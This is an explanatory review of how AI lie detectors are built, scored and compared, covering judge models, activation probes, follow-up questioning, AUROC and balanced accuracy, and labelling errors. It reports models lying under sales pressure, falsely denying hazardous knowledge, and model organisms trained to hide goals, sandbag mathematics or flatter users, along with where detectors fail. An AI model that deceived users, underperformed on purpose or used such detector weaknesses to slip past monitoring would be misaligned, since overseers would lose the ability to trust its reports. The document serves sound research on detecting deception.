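# Measuring, reporting and comparing the accuracy of AI deception detectors

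## What a deception detector is and how its accuracy is counted

A deception detector is a tool that scores how likely an AI system's answer is to be a lie. Most of these systems are large language models, the programs behind chatbots and the software agents that carry out tasks for a user. These models sometimes assert things that they demonstrably have the information to identify as false. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, play a pet-shop salesperson with a sales quota. When a buyer asked about the health of an illness-prone breed, the model answered that the breed was known for living long, although it had no instruction to lie. Developers and outside auditors want detectors that pick out such answers, so that they can audit a model before release or investigate why it misbehaved afterwards.

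Most researchers count an answer as a lie when the model states something it believes to be false. The belief condition separates lies from hallucinations, which are false statements a model makes in error. In everyday usage, lying also requires an intention to mislead, but detector studies often leave that out because nobody has a clear way to establish what a language model intends. Belief is hardly easier to establish, but researchers have a rough test. They ask the same question neutrally, giving the model no reason to lie, and if it answers consistently, they take that answer as its belief. They call the model they are testing the subject model.

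### Four kinds of detector

The simplest detector is a second language model, the judge, prompted to read the conversation and say whether the subject model lied. A judge needs only the text, so anyone who can see a conversation can run one. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) asked their judge for a short analysis of the transcript ending in a score from 1 to 100. They also asked the subject model directly, "Did you lie?" The judge did better across model sizes, perhaps because a model that is playing a role stays in character when asked about itself. Judges have trouble when the text doesn't show whether the model lied. For example, a model's claim not to know something reads the same whether or not it is true. Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers from four models that Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025,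 includes many false denials of hazardous knowledge that the models have shown elsewhere. According to *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026), the judge was the strongest detector overall on Liars' Bench but could not detect those false denials.

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A judge that also sees this reasoning can compare what the model worked out with what it then told the user. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) built several model organisms for *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute. Model organisms are models trained to show a hidden behaviour so that researchers can test detectors on them. One of these models writes in its reasoning that it knows the user is female, then replies that it has no information about the user's gender. The judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, saw the full transcript,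 including the reasoning. The researchers removed the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) so that the judge could not read an order to lie there. This kind of detector needs the raw reasoning, which not every company shows to outsiders, and it works only to the extent that the reasoning reflects what produced the answer.

A probe takes as its input the subject model's activations rather than its text. These are the numbers that the model computes internally, layer by layer, as it processes each piece of text. A probe is usually a logistic regression, in which training finds one weight for each of these numbers and an answer's score is based on the weighted sum. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) compared eight earlier linear probes and found that they differ mainly in their training data. One was trained on plain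 true and false statements about cities and translations. Others were trained on a single fact placed after an instruction to be honest and again after an instruction to be dishonest, or on short role-plays in which a character has a reason to deceive. The simplest takes the difference between the activations at "Yes" and at "No" after the question "Are you being deceptive?" Some probes are used only after a follow-up question. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes a version in which the question is "Was your last response deceptive?", the answer "No" is filled in for the model, and the probe scores the activations at that point. All probes need access to the model's internals while it runs, so in practice only the developer can use them, or anyone if the developer has published the weights.

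The advantages of probes are that they take little compute to run and might catch a lie that leaves no trace in the text. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) tested the second advantage with two model organisms that both deny having the same hidden goal. One denial is true and the other is a lie. With the reasoning removed, the two sets of transcripts look alike, yet the probe flagged 94% of the lying denials and 3% of the honest ones. The probe is a small neural network that takes in several layers and many words at once, which makes it much larger than a logistic regression, and the researchers trained it on about 150,000 transcripts. It did worse on a model trained to underperform at mathematics, where it ranked lies above honest denials only slightly more often than chance. The researchers suspect that this model does not hold the belief it is supposed to be hiding.

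The last kind of detector asks the subject model further questions and classifies the replies. Pacchiardi and colleagues wrote 48 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the suspected lie. Some mention lying, some are factual ("Is Venezuela located in Asia?"), and some are close to nonsense. The detector appends one question to the conversation, records the reply, resets the conversation to the point just after the suspected lie, and repeats this for each question. A logistic regression, trained on lies and honest answers from GPT-3.5, then turns the 48 replies into a probability that the original answer was a lie. The method needs no access to weights or activations, only a chat interface that lets the user rewind. It works better in nearly all of their experiments if the interface also gives the probabilities that the model assigned to "yes" and "no". GPT-3.5 never admitted to a lie when the researchers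 asked directly whether it had just told one.

### From a score to four counts

Whatever its input, a deception detector outputs a score, and someone has to choose the threshold, which is how high the score must be for an answer to count as a lie. Cooney and colleagues used a rule of thumb to set the threshold at 8 for their judge, which graded answers from 0 to 10. For their probes, they used the score that flags 1% of a model's answers to ordinary requests.

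Once a detector has a threshold, every answer in a test set falls into one of four groups: lies it flags (true positives), lies it misses (false negatives), honest answers it flags (false positives) and honest answers it passes (true negatives). Nearly all the measures in the literature are ratios of these counts. The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of lies that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of honest answers that it flags. Accuracy is the share of all answers that it classifies correctly. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers passed. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are lies.

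Suppose a test set holds 200 lies and 200 honest answers, and a detector flags 160 of the lies and 20 of the honest answers. Suppose a second test set holds 20 lies and 380 honest answers, and the same detector still flags 80% of the lies and 10% of the honest answers. The table compares the detector's results on both sets with those of a rule that calls every answer honest.

| | Detector, 200 lies and 200 honest | Detector, 20 lies and 380 honest | "Everything is honest", 20 lies and 380 honest |
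|---|---|---|---|
| Lies flagged | 160 | 16 | 0 |
| Lies missed | 40 | 4 | 20 |
| Honest answers flagged | 20 | 38 | 0 |
| Honest answers passed | 180 | 342 | 380 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Accuracy | 85% | 89.5% | 95% |
| Balanced accuracy | 85% | 85% | 50% |
| Precision | 89% | 30% | undefined |

The detector is equally good in the first two columns, yet its accuracy rises by four and a half points and its precision falls to about a third of what it was. Accuracy moves because it is a weighted average. If *b* is the base rate, the share of all answers that are lies, then

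accuracy = *b* × (true positive rate) + (1 − *b*) × (1 − false positive rate).

With *b* at one half, this gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.85. With *b* at 5%, the result is 0.895, because the 90% success rate on honest answers gets 95% of the weight. The rule that never flags anything scores higher, at 95%, because it gets every honest answer right and 95% of the answers are honest. Balanced accuracy fixes both weights at one half, whatever the mix, so it stays at 85% for the detector and is 50%, the score of pure guessing, for the rule. Precision drops because the detector now flags 38 honest answers along with the 16 lies.

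A plain accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without the base rate. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) reports that its probes reach more than 90% accuracy at telling deceptive arguments from honest ones. It also reports about 50% for probes on the model's early layers and calls this near-random, which suggests that the test set was split about evenly. On an evenly split set, accuracy and balanced accuracy are the same. Cooney and colleagues report balanced accuracy directly. Their judge, which reads the model's reasoning, scored between 0.74 and 0.99 on most subject models, but only 0.52 to 0.60 on Llama 3.3 70B and three older Gemma models. Those four write no separate reasoning, so the judge presumably had little evidence beyond a wrong answer, which could equally have been a mistake.

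AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a detector separates lies from honest answers without fixing a single threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, with ties counting as half. For example, if two lies score 9 and 5, and three honest answers score 6, 3 and 2, the lie scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 means chance, and anything below 0.5 means the detector tends to score honest answers higher than lies. Al Zami and colleagues cite a probe with an AUROC of 0.12 on the false denials of knowledge in Liars' Bench, which means that it scored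 the honest answer higher in about 88% of pairs.

A detector can rank responses well by how deceptive they are and still classify them poorly. On the model organisms of Cooney and colleagues, a probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions had a median AUROC of 0.75 but a median balanced accuracy of 0.52. For any single detector, an AUROC of 0.75 guarantees that some threshold would give a balanced accuracy of at least about 0.65, so much of the shortfall in balanced accuracy probably comes from the choice of threshold. Hopkins and colleagues prefer AUROC because a badly chosen threshold cannot lower it, but anyone who wants to use a detector must choose a threshold.

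Two published figures may thus differ for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the detectors. The studies may label deception differently. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) counts any report that materially misleads the user, including one that conceals a problem without stating anything false. One study may report AUROC and another balanced accuracy. The studies may also choose thresholds differently. When Cooney and colleagues corrected the threshold procedure in an earlier probe study, the true positive rate on one dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%. The baseline may be guessing in one study and a well-prompted judge in another. The fine-tuned detectors of Hopkins and colleagues barely beat such a judge on unfamiliar kinds of lie. One study's test material may be easier than another's. When von Klinski and colleagues put true and false answers under the same role-play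 instruction, one probe's AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.328. Finally, the base rate may differ, and that alone can produce a gap between accuracy and precision as large as the one in the table.

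## Checking that the answers labelled as lies are lies

Every measure in the previous section assumes that someone has already sorted the test answers into lies and honest answers. Looking up the facts shows whether an answer is false, but not whether the model believes it. A test set that doesn't check belief may score detectors on how well they spot mistakes. Cooney and colleagues give the example of a model that developers fine-tune to claim the sky is green. The model may say this while still knowing that the sky is blue, in which case it lies. It may also say the same words because it has come to believe them, or as a learned reflex, with no internal sense of saying something false. If the test set labels every such claim a lie, a detector's score falls when it correctly does not flag a sincere or reflexive one.

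Hollinsworth and colleagues note that a model can lie by saying something true that it believes is false. For example, a model that wrongly believes Sydney is the capital of Australia lies when it answers "Canberra".

### Belief and intent

Studies also disagree about whether saying something the model believes to be false is enough to count as a lie. EleutherAI, a research group that competed in a lie-detection contest in July 2026, discusses an answer that Liars' Bench counts as deceptive. The model first says that Ankara is in Turkey, not Luxembourg. It then announces that it will give a deceptive answer for the purpose of the exercise, and ends by stating that Ankara is a city in Luxembourg. If contradicting its own belief is enough, the model has lied. If a lie also requires an intention to mislead, it hasn't, because it told the reader the truth and warned that a falsehood was coming.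 Similarly, someone who sarcastically says "Great weather today" in heavy rain believes the words to be false but doesn't expect to fool anyone.

*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) gives the best defence of the belief-only definition. Wang and colleagues want methods that will still work when a model knows more than its overseers, who then have no outside source to check it against. Overseers with access only to the model can hope to catch only the false statements that the model could recognise as false, and those are exactly the statements that the belief-only definition counts as lies. A detector based on this definition may also flag false answers that a developer asked for, but the developer can ignore those flags. Wang and colleagues also count a false statement as a lie if the model was confused when it made the statement but generally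 knows better. Cooney and colleagues instead require the model to know that it is lying in the context where it lies, so that detectors can look for a signal of the lying itself. The difference matters most for probes, because a probe is unlikely to find such a signal in a model that had lost track of the truth while it wrote.

Some studies include intent in their definition of a lie without testing for it. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's belief and that the model intends someone to accept. It addresses intent through the design of its 1,500 examples, which ask for things like press statements and grant proposals, where a false answer could plausibly mislead an audience, but the label depends only on the statement and the belief. It also excludes lies of omission. Hopkins and colleagues told their reviewing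 model not to infer intent, but their instructions list omissions, evasions and half-truths as kinds of lie. An answer that leaves out a product recall without denying it could therefore be a lie in their dataset but not in MASK.

### Asking neutrally, then under pressure

Most datasets use some version of the MASK procedure. Each example starts from a proposition with a gap to fill, such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 [was/was not] above 5%." The researchers put the model in a situation where the truth is inconvenient and record what it says. In separate conversations, they ask about the same proposition three times without pressure, and for yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions to check whether the belief is consistent. A language model then identifies which version of the proposition each reply supports, and a program compares the results. If the model's statement under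 pressure differs from its neutral answers, the example counts as a lie.

Ren and colleagues count two other outcomes separately from lying. A model that avoids committing under pressure counts as evasive, and one whose answers to neutral prompts are inconsistent or show no knowledge counts as having no belief. Without the second category, a model that guessed twice and gave different answers would appear to have lied. The researchers checked the pipeline by labelling 150 examples by hand, and their final labels matched the automated ones 86.4% of the time.

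Studies use different standards for a stable belief. In two of their five test settings, Wang and colleagues sampled 20 neutral answers per question and kept the questions that the model answered correctly at least 75% of the time. On a question with two options, a model that guessed at random each time would pass about 2% of the time. Hopkins and colleagues compared a neutral answer with one given under pressure and sent every contradiction to GPT-5, which was given the ground truth and removed borderline cases.

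It is easiest to establish what a model believes when the evidence is in the conversation. If a model misreports a result that a tool has just returned, researchers don't need to question the model to find out what it believed. Hollinsworth and colleagues built their training set of 163,016 transcripts from such cases and from cases involving well-known facts, and estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. They made this estimate by comparing the labels with the judgments of another language model, Claude Fable 5, so it excludes any mistakes that model shares with the labels. The approach also cannot cover lies about hidden goals, because nothing in the transcript contradicts them.

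### When a contradiction is not a lie

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that a model can contradict itself between two contexts without lying in either. They focus mainly on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to create false beliefs to achieve something. They say much the same problems arise for the broader category of statements a model knows are false.

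A model may give a wrong answer as a trained reflex, without trying to make anyone believe it. Similarly, a dog that whines at the door may have learned only that whining gets it into the garden, and have no view about what its owner thinks. Pacchiardi and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give wrong answers whenever the user was called Alice. Smith and colleagues think it more likely that this model is carrying out a trained response than that it wants Alice to believe anything. To tell the two apart, researchers have to vary the situation. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, that suggests a habit. The same kind of experiment is possible with a model, but few datasets include it.

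Role-play is harder to deal with because so many pressure prompts depend on it. In one MASK example, the model is a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure, but it included stage directions about its ramrod posture and the adrenaline in its veins. This reply would count as dishonest under MASK, but it reads more like fiction, and a novelist who writes a lying character is not lying to the reader. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would be likely to meet such prompts in real use, and the larger, newer models answered no for most of the MASK scenarios. A yes-or-no question might itself draw attention to how artificial a scenario is, so the researchers also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro what job the person writing such a prompt would probably have.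 For parts of MASK, it very often guessed AI safety or machine-learning researcher, which it rarely guessed for prompts from real users.

A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. The prompt "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect, which suggests that Gemini was not just following instructions. In the MASK scenarios, by contrast, telling the model that it could stop role-playing almost always got it to state its real identity again. If Gemini believed it was Qwen, then "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake, and the neutral question asked in another conversation measured a belief that Gemini no longer held.

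The usual procedure still has some value despite these objections. If a model denies a plain fact only when the truth would put it at a disadvantage, and otherwise states the fact correctly every time it is asked, lying is a reasonable explanation. Hopkins and colleagues add that something has gone wrong whether or not we call it lying. The objections are strongest for role-play and for models trained to give false answers, which together supply a large part of the available test material.

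### Verifying a hidden belief

Neutral questions are of little use with a model organism trained to deny its secret in every context. Its builders need another way to show that it holds the belief, and any such method is itself a way of detecting the lie. Cooney and colleagues call this a form of circularity. Researchers can only build test cases in which their own detection method works in at least one setting, so the tests leave out lies that no method can yet detect.

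Wang and colleagues trained a password-locked model to imitate a weaker model on mathematics problems unless the prompt contains a password. To show that the model knows its password-free answers are wrong, they quoted its solutions back to it and asked whether the solutions contained false statements. The model separated wrong solutions from right ones with an AUROC of 0.87. This is decent evidence that it believes the wrong solutions are wrong, and the test is also a lie detector of the kind the study set out to evaluate. The researchers found weaker evidence by having the model write the user's next message, which called the solution wrong for 77% of the wrong solutions and 40% of the right ones.

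A confession is no better as proof of what a model believes, at least for some models. Llama 3.3 70B is the base for many published model organisms. Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary version, which has no secret, 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden objectives and training. It confessed falsely on four, for example by saying that it had a hidden objective. It also confessed falsely on three of 11 questions about deliberate underperformance. On questions about four specific hidden behaviours, it confessed falsely between 17.5% and 20% of the time, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models. An admission from a model organism built on Llama may therefore be weak evidence of what it believes. Cooney and colleagues also surveyed seven families of published model organisms and found limited evidence that the models believe what they are supposed to be hiding.

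They built their own models on Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, which write out their reasoning, and gave each model one of seven hidden behaviours. One kind of model assumes the user is female, another assumes the user is male, and both deny knowing the user's gender. A third makes deliberate mistakes on mathematics questions in English. The other four dodge requests that could increase animal suffering, flatter users who seem to work at the AI company Anthropic, invent citations on AI safety, or subtly promote themselves. One of the 14 combinations of base model and behaviour did not lie consistently enough, which left 13 models.

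For each behaviour, the researchers wrote a system prompt describing what the model should do and how it should respond when asked about it. Claude 4.7 Opus then wrote about 2,000 questions, some meant to trigger the behaviour and some just outside its scope, and the researchers added ordinary trivia. The Qwen model answered all of these with the system prompt in place, and GPT-5.5 made small edits to keep the transcripts consistent. The researchers then removed the system prompt and fine-tuned the model on the edited transcripts, so that it behaves as if the prompt were still there. They test the model with direct questions about the hidden behaviour and control questions of the same form about things it has no reason to hide. For instance, a model with a secret about the user's gender also gets questions about the user's age and hair colour.

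To verify belief, Cooney and colleagues discarded every answer whose written reasoning did not clearly show it. The training transcripts contained such reasoning, which the model may have learned to recite, so they also gave the gender and mathematics models new tasks in which the belief matters but nobody asks about it. One task was to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. The gender models acted on their trained belief in 60% of cases on Qwen 3.5 and 78% on Qwen 3.6. An earlier model that should have assumed a female user assumed a male one in 23% of cases in the same test. The mathematics models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of unfamiliar problems. The seven models with the other behaviours did not go through these tests, so the evidence for their beliefs is mainly their written reasoning.

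The filter on reasoning also favours judges that read the reasoning. Such a judge sees the passages that persuaded the researchers to keep the answer as a lie, and the filter has already removed any lie that the model didn't mention in its reasoning. Cooney and colleagues say that this is part of why their judge outperformed the probes on these models. Smith and colleagues had warned of a related problem, that a test with labels taken from written reasoning cannot distinguish a detector of deception from a detector of deception that the model spells out. The judge's score therefore applies to models that write down what they are hiding. Hiding the reasoning from the judge would remove its direct advantage, but the test would still contain only lies that the model had written about.

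### What the label audits found

Hopkins and colleagues first labelled answers by simple rules. For sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion, they labelled an answer as a lie if it moved towards the user's view after a hint. But a hint can also change an answer at random, in either direction, and the rule counted every random move towards the user's view as a lie. When GPT-5 reviewed the candidate lies, about 25% of the labels changed. For self-sycophancy, in which a model defends its own earlier output against the evidence, 46% changed.

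GPT-5 was a fallible reviewer. The researchers chose it from five models because it agreed most often with a human annotator. She was one of the researchers, and she labelled at most ten examples of each kind of lie. GPT-5 matched her labels on all the sycophancy examples, 80% of the factual ones and 60% of those from games. Eight matches in ten examples are consistent with a true agreement rate anywhere from about half to nearly all. The researchers write that they find it difficult to trust even their best labels.

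Cooney and colleagues audited the Harm Pressure questions in Liars' Bench, which other researchers have used or adapted. The questions come from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. If a model answers correctly when the question is harmless but wrongly when the user states a harmful purpose, it may be lying to prevent harm. Cooney and colleagues reviewed the questions using a helpful-only model, which lacks the usual training to refuse dangerous requests. It classified 20% of the WMDP questions as having a wrong answer marked as correct, 8% as ambiguous or having several right answers, and 2% as having no right answer. When they used it to check answers from Llama 3.3 70B, it disagreed with the answer key for 34% of the samples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest.

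These percentages measure faults in the answer key, which do not always make a label wrong. If Llama believes the key's wrong answer and contradicts it under pressure, it is still lying. But if a question has two defensible answers, Llama may switch between them without lying. Such questions are probably more common among the supposed lies, because an answer is labelled a lie only if it changes. This could explain why the percentage is so much higher there.

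A set with fewer wrong labels is possible. Wang and colleagues wrote their own Harm Pressure questions and filtered them with a helpful-only model. The reviewer marked one label in that set as incorrect, a judgement Cooney and colleagues disagreed with, and flagged another 15 questions as possibly ambiguous. A reviewer of the same kind as the filter would probably find few problems, so some of the improvement may come from the method of checking.

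### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose that a share *a* of the answers labelled as lies are really honest, and a share *b* of the answers labelled honest are really lies. Suppose also that the errors are independent of the detector's score, so that a mislabelled honest answer tends to score like any other honest answer, and a mislabelled lie like any other lie. Let *t* be the detector's true positive rate and *f* its false positive rate, both measured against correct labels. Among the labelled lies, the detector flags a share *t* of the real ones and a share *f* of the rest, and the same reasoning applies to the labelled honest answers:

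flagged share of labelled lies = (1 − *a*)*t* + *af*

flagged share of labelled honest answers = (1 − *b*)*f* + *bt*

Subtracting the second line from the first gives (1 − *a* − *b*)(*t* − *f*). Balanced accuracy is 0.5 + (*t* − *f*)/2, so

observed balanced accuracy − 0.5 = (1 − *a* − *b*) × (true balanced accuracy − 0.5).

AUROC follows the same rule. Draw one labelled lie and one labelled honest answer at random. With probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) both labels are right, and the labelled lie scores higher with a probability equal to the true AUROC. With probability *ab* both are wrong, and that probability becomes 1 minus the true AUROC. In all other cases the pair consists of two lies or two honest answers, and the chance is one half. Adding these up gives

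observed AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − *a* − *b*) × (true AUROC − 0.5).

Label errors of this kind therefore pull every score towards 0.5, and even a perfect detector cannot score above 1 − (*a* + *b*)/2. The table shows the effect for three levels of error. In the last row, every disagreement in the Harm Pressure audit counts as a wrong label, and in the row above it, half of them do.

| Labelled lies that are wrong (*a*) | Labelled honest answers that are wrong (*b*) | Score of a perfect detector | Score of a detector whose true value is 0.80 |
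|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74% | 0.74% | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 17% | 6.5% | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 34% | 13% | 0.77 | 0.66 |

If the audit figures were true error rates, a published score of 0.70 on this set would correspond to a true value of about 0.88. But the reviewer also makes mistakes, so its disagreement with a label doesn't prove the label wrong, and it can approve a wrong label if it makes the same mistake. Cooney and colleagues checked some of its WMDP verdicts by hand and found a similarly high error rate in the questions, but say they do not know how much the faulty labels affect later results. The formula is therefore better for showing how far off a score could be than for correcting it.

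The assumption of independence can also fail, and then wrong labels may raise a score. Suppose a test set labels every answer that moves towards the user's opinion as a lie. It has 100 such answers, 40 of which moved at random and are honest, and 100 honest answers that did not move. A detector that flags every answer agreeing with the user gets a balanced accuracy of 100% against these labels. Against correct labels, it catches all 60 lies but also flags 40 of the 140 honest answers, for a balanced accuracy of about 86%. With *a* at 40% and *b* at zero, the formula gives a maximum score of 80%. A higher score suggests that the detector makes some of the same mistakes as the labels, or that the audit overestimated the errors. Hopkins and colleagues suspect that something like this happened with their own detectors, which may have learned the pattern of agreement in the sycophancy data and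 the change of context in the role-plays.

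## Choosing an accuracy measure

Researchers with a well-labelled test set still have to decide which measure to report first. The main candidates are AUROC, balanced accuracy, recall at a fixed low false positive rate, and d′ (d-prime), which is the distance between the average scores of lies and honest answers, measured in standard deviations. These measures can rank the same detectors differently.

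### A contest that changed its measure

Aletheia's Quest was a month-long contest in July 2026 to build lie detectors. The research group Cadenza Labs led it with the National Deep Inference Fabric, which runs large open models for researchers. Nine other teams produced the datasets. EleutherAI, one of the competitors, describes subject models from three families (Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Nemotron 3 Super) with 27 to 120 billion parameters. The organisers also fine-tuned versions that lied in different styles, including a version of Gemma that called Somalia a type of pasta.

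In the black-box track, a detector could read the conversation, question the subject model and use a small judge model, Qwen 3.5 9B. In the white-box track, it could also use the subject model's activations and output probabilities. Detectors had no internet access and at most 30 minutes to process a dataset of 400 transcripts. Thirty teams signed up and 19 submitted a detector.

For each transcript, a detector returned a score and a yes-or-no decision, so the organisers could calculate AUROC from the scores and balanced accuracy from the decisions. The leaderboard ranked teams on two validation sets, Iris and Notus, by balanced accuracy for the first three weeks and by AUROC after that. Before the contest began, the rules on its website, Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), already based the final ranking on average AUROC on held-out test sets, so the change made the leaderboard use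 the same measure.

On Iris, the organisers' baseline judge had an average AUROC of 0.961 and an average balanced accuracy of 0.821. EleutherAI thinks the judge had arguably solved Iris by AUROC, which makes other results on that set less meaningful. By balanced accuracy, there was still plenty of room to improve. EleutherAI's own black-box detector raised AUROC on Iris only from 0.961 to 0.966, but raised balanced accuracy from 0.821 to 0.901. The choice of measure also changed the ranking of two baseline probes. Averaged over both sets, the "mean probe" beat the "follow-up probe" on AUROC (0.644 to 0.632) but lost on balanced accuracy (0.538 to 0.555).

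The judge's two figures differ partly because the measures have different scales, and partly because its threshold was poor. If no threshold gives a balanced accuracy above *B*, the true positive rate never exceeds the false positive rate by more than 2*B* − 1, and this limits the area under the curve. Turned around, the limit says that

best balanced accuracy ≥ 1 − √((1 − AUROC)/2).

An AUROC of 0.961 guarantees that some threshold gives a balanced accuracy of at least 0.86. If the judge's decisions came from a threshold on its scores, that threshold was at least four points worse than the best one. The gap was larger for one baseline probe on the Qwen transcripts in Iris. Its AUROC of 0.854 guarantees that some threshold gives at least 0.73, but its balanced accuracy was 0.500, no better than flagging everything.

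### AUROC

AUROC is the right measure to lead with when the question is whether a detector's scores carry information about lying and nobody has chosen a threshold. *Beyond Liars' Bench* uses it to compare how well different representations of a model's activations separate lies from truthful answers. The paper leaves performance at strict false positive rates to later work, but says that detectors in real use need strict limits on false positives.

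AUROC's weakness is that it averages over every false positive rate, including rates that no user would accept. Suppose 2% of honest answers score above every lie, and the other 98% score below every lie. The AUROC is 0.98, but a threshold that flags 1% of honest answers catches no lies. Now suppose that 2% of lies score below every honest answer, and the other 98% score above every honest answer. The AUROC is still 0.98, but a threshold that flags 1% of honest answers catches 98% of the lies.

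Averaging AUROC over several datasets also hides differences between them. The baseline judge averaged 0.758 over the two validation sets, but scored 0.961 on Iris and 0.556 on Notus. Because researchers calculate AUROC separately for each dataset, the average is unaffected if all the scores on one dataset are higher than all the scores on another. That difference would matter to a user who applies a single threshold to both. Al Zami and colleagues describe a probe that ranks false denials of knowledge well when it reads the middle layer of Llama 3.3 70B, but flags none of them at a threshold that flags 1% of the model's answers to ordinary instructions.

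### Balanced accuracy

Balanced accuracy measures how well a detector works at its chosen threshold. It is sensible to report it first when the threshold was fixed before the test and missing 1% of the lies is about as bad as flagging 1% of the honest answers. This may be the case for an auditor who asks a model a few dozen questions about suspected secrets, since many of the answers could be lies and a person can check every flagged answer.

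Balanced accuracy doesn't show which kind of error a detector makes. A detector that flags 62% of lies and 2% of honest answers has a balanced accuracy of 80%, and so does one that flags 90% of lies and 30% of honest answers. The second raises 15 times as many false alarms and would be useless for monitoring a model that is nearly always honest. Reporting AUROC alongside balanced accuracy usually shows whether a low figure comes from how the detector ranks answers or from where its threshold is set.

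### Recall at a low false positive rate

Someone who monitors a large volume of mostly honest answers needs a detector with a very low false alarm rate. The useful figure is then the share of lies it catches when it flags, say, 1% of honest answers. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) also says that this figure can matter more than AUROC in high-stakes uses where monitoring is expensive.

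The share of lies caught at a fixed false positive rate can distinguish detectors that AUROC can't. Al Zami and colleagues built one detector from the difference between a model's average activations in deceptive and honest role-plays, and another by adding a component that measures whether the model knows the answer. On Llama, the two had about the same average AUROC, but the combined detector caught fewer lies at strict thresholds. Across the study's four models and six detectors, the best result was 47% of lies caught when the threshold flagged 1% of the honest answers in each dataset.

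Recall at a 1% false positive rate depends heavily on which honest answers are used to measure the 1%. In the example of the false denials above, they were answers to ordinary instructions, which may score quite differently from honest answers to questions about hazardous knowledge. Recall at 1% also depends on the few honest answers with the highest scores. With 27 honest answers, a single false alarm gives a false positive rate of 3.7%. The figure also doesn't show how the detector would do at 5% or 10%, which may be acceptable to a user with more time for checking. It is the best figure to report first for a monitoring tool, provided the study has several hundred honest answers and reports where they came from.

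### d′ and the conversions

Comparing studies that report different measures requires a common scale, and d′ can provide one. Suppose the scores of honest answers follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of lies follow the same curve shifted up by d′. The shift then determines every other measure. Let Φ(*x*) be the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*, and let Φ⁻¹ be its inverse, so that Φ(1.28) is about 0.90 and Φ⁻¹(0.90) is about 1.28.

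The difference between the score of a random lie and that of a random honest answer is also normal, with mean d′ and standard deviation √2. AUROC is the probability that this difference is above zero, so

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2).

The best threshold for balanced accuracy is halfway between the two means. It is d′/2 away from each, so the detector classifies the same share of each group correctly:

best balanced accuracy = Φ(d′/2).

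A threshold that flags a share *f* of honest answers is at −Φ⁻¹(*f*), which is 2.33 for a rate of 1%. The share of lies above it is

recall at false positive rate *f* = Φ(d′ + Φ⁻¹(*f*)).

An AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to a d′ of about 1.81, since Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28 and d′ is 1.28 × √2. The best balanced accuracy is then Φ(1.81 / 2), or 0.82, and recall at 1% false positives is Φ(1.81 − 2.33), or 30%. The table gives the same conversions for other AUROCs.

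| AUROC | d′ | Best balanced accuracy | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 2% | 10% |
| 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 6% | 18% |
| 0.80 | 1.19 | 0.72 | 13% | 32% |
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 0.82 | 30% | 57% |
| 0.95 | 2.33 | 0.88 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.99 | 3.29 | 0.95 | 83% | 95% |

Under these assumptions, even a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 misses seven lies in ten at a strict threshold. The same gain in AUROC also corresponds to a larger gain in d′ near the top of the scale. Going from 0.95 to 0.99 adds almost twice as much to d′ as going from 0.90 to 0.95.

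By the same formulas, the judge's AUROC of 0.961 on Iris corresponds to a best balanced accuracy of 0.89, so about half of the 14-point gap between its AUROC and its balanced accuracy would remain even with the best threshold. EleutherAI's detector achieved the best balanced accuracy the formulas give for it, 0.90, so nearly all of its advantage over the judge on Iris probably came from a better threshold.

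One pair of rates is enough to estimate d′, because the recall formula rearranges to

d′ = Φ⁻¹(true positive rate) − Φ⁻¹(false positive rate).

A detector that flags 80% of lies and 10% of honest answers has a d′ of 0.84 + 1.28, or 2.12, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.93. Readers can therefore use d′ to compare a study that gives only those two rates with one that gives only AUROC. Within a single study, researchers have little reason to use d′ as the main measure, since they have the scores and can calculate the other measures directly. Like AUROC, d′ also doesn't show the threshold, and it means little if the scores are far from normally distributed.

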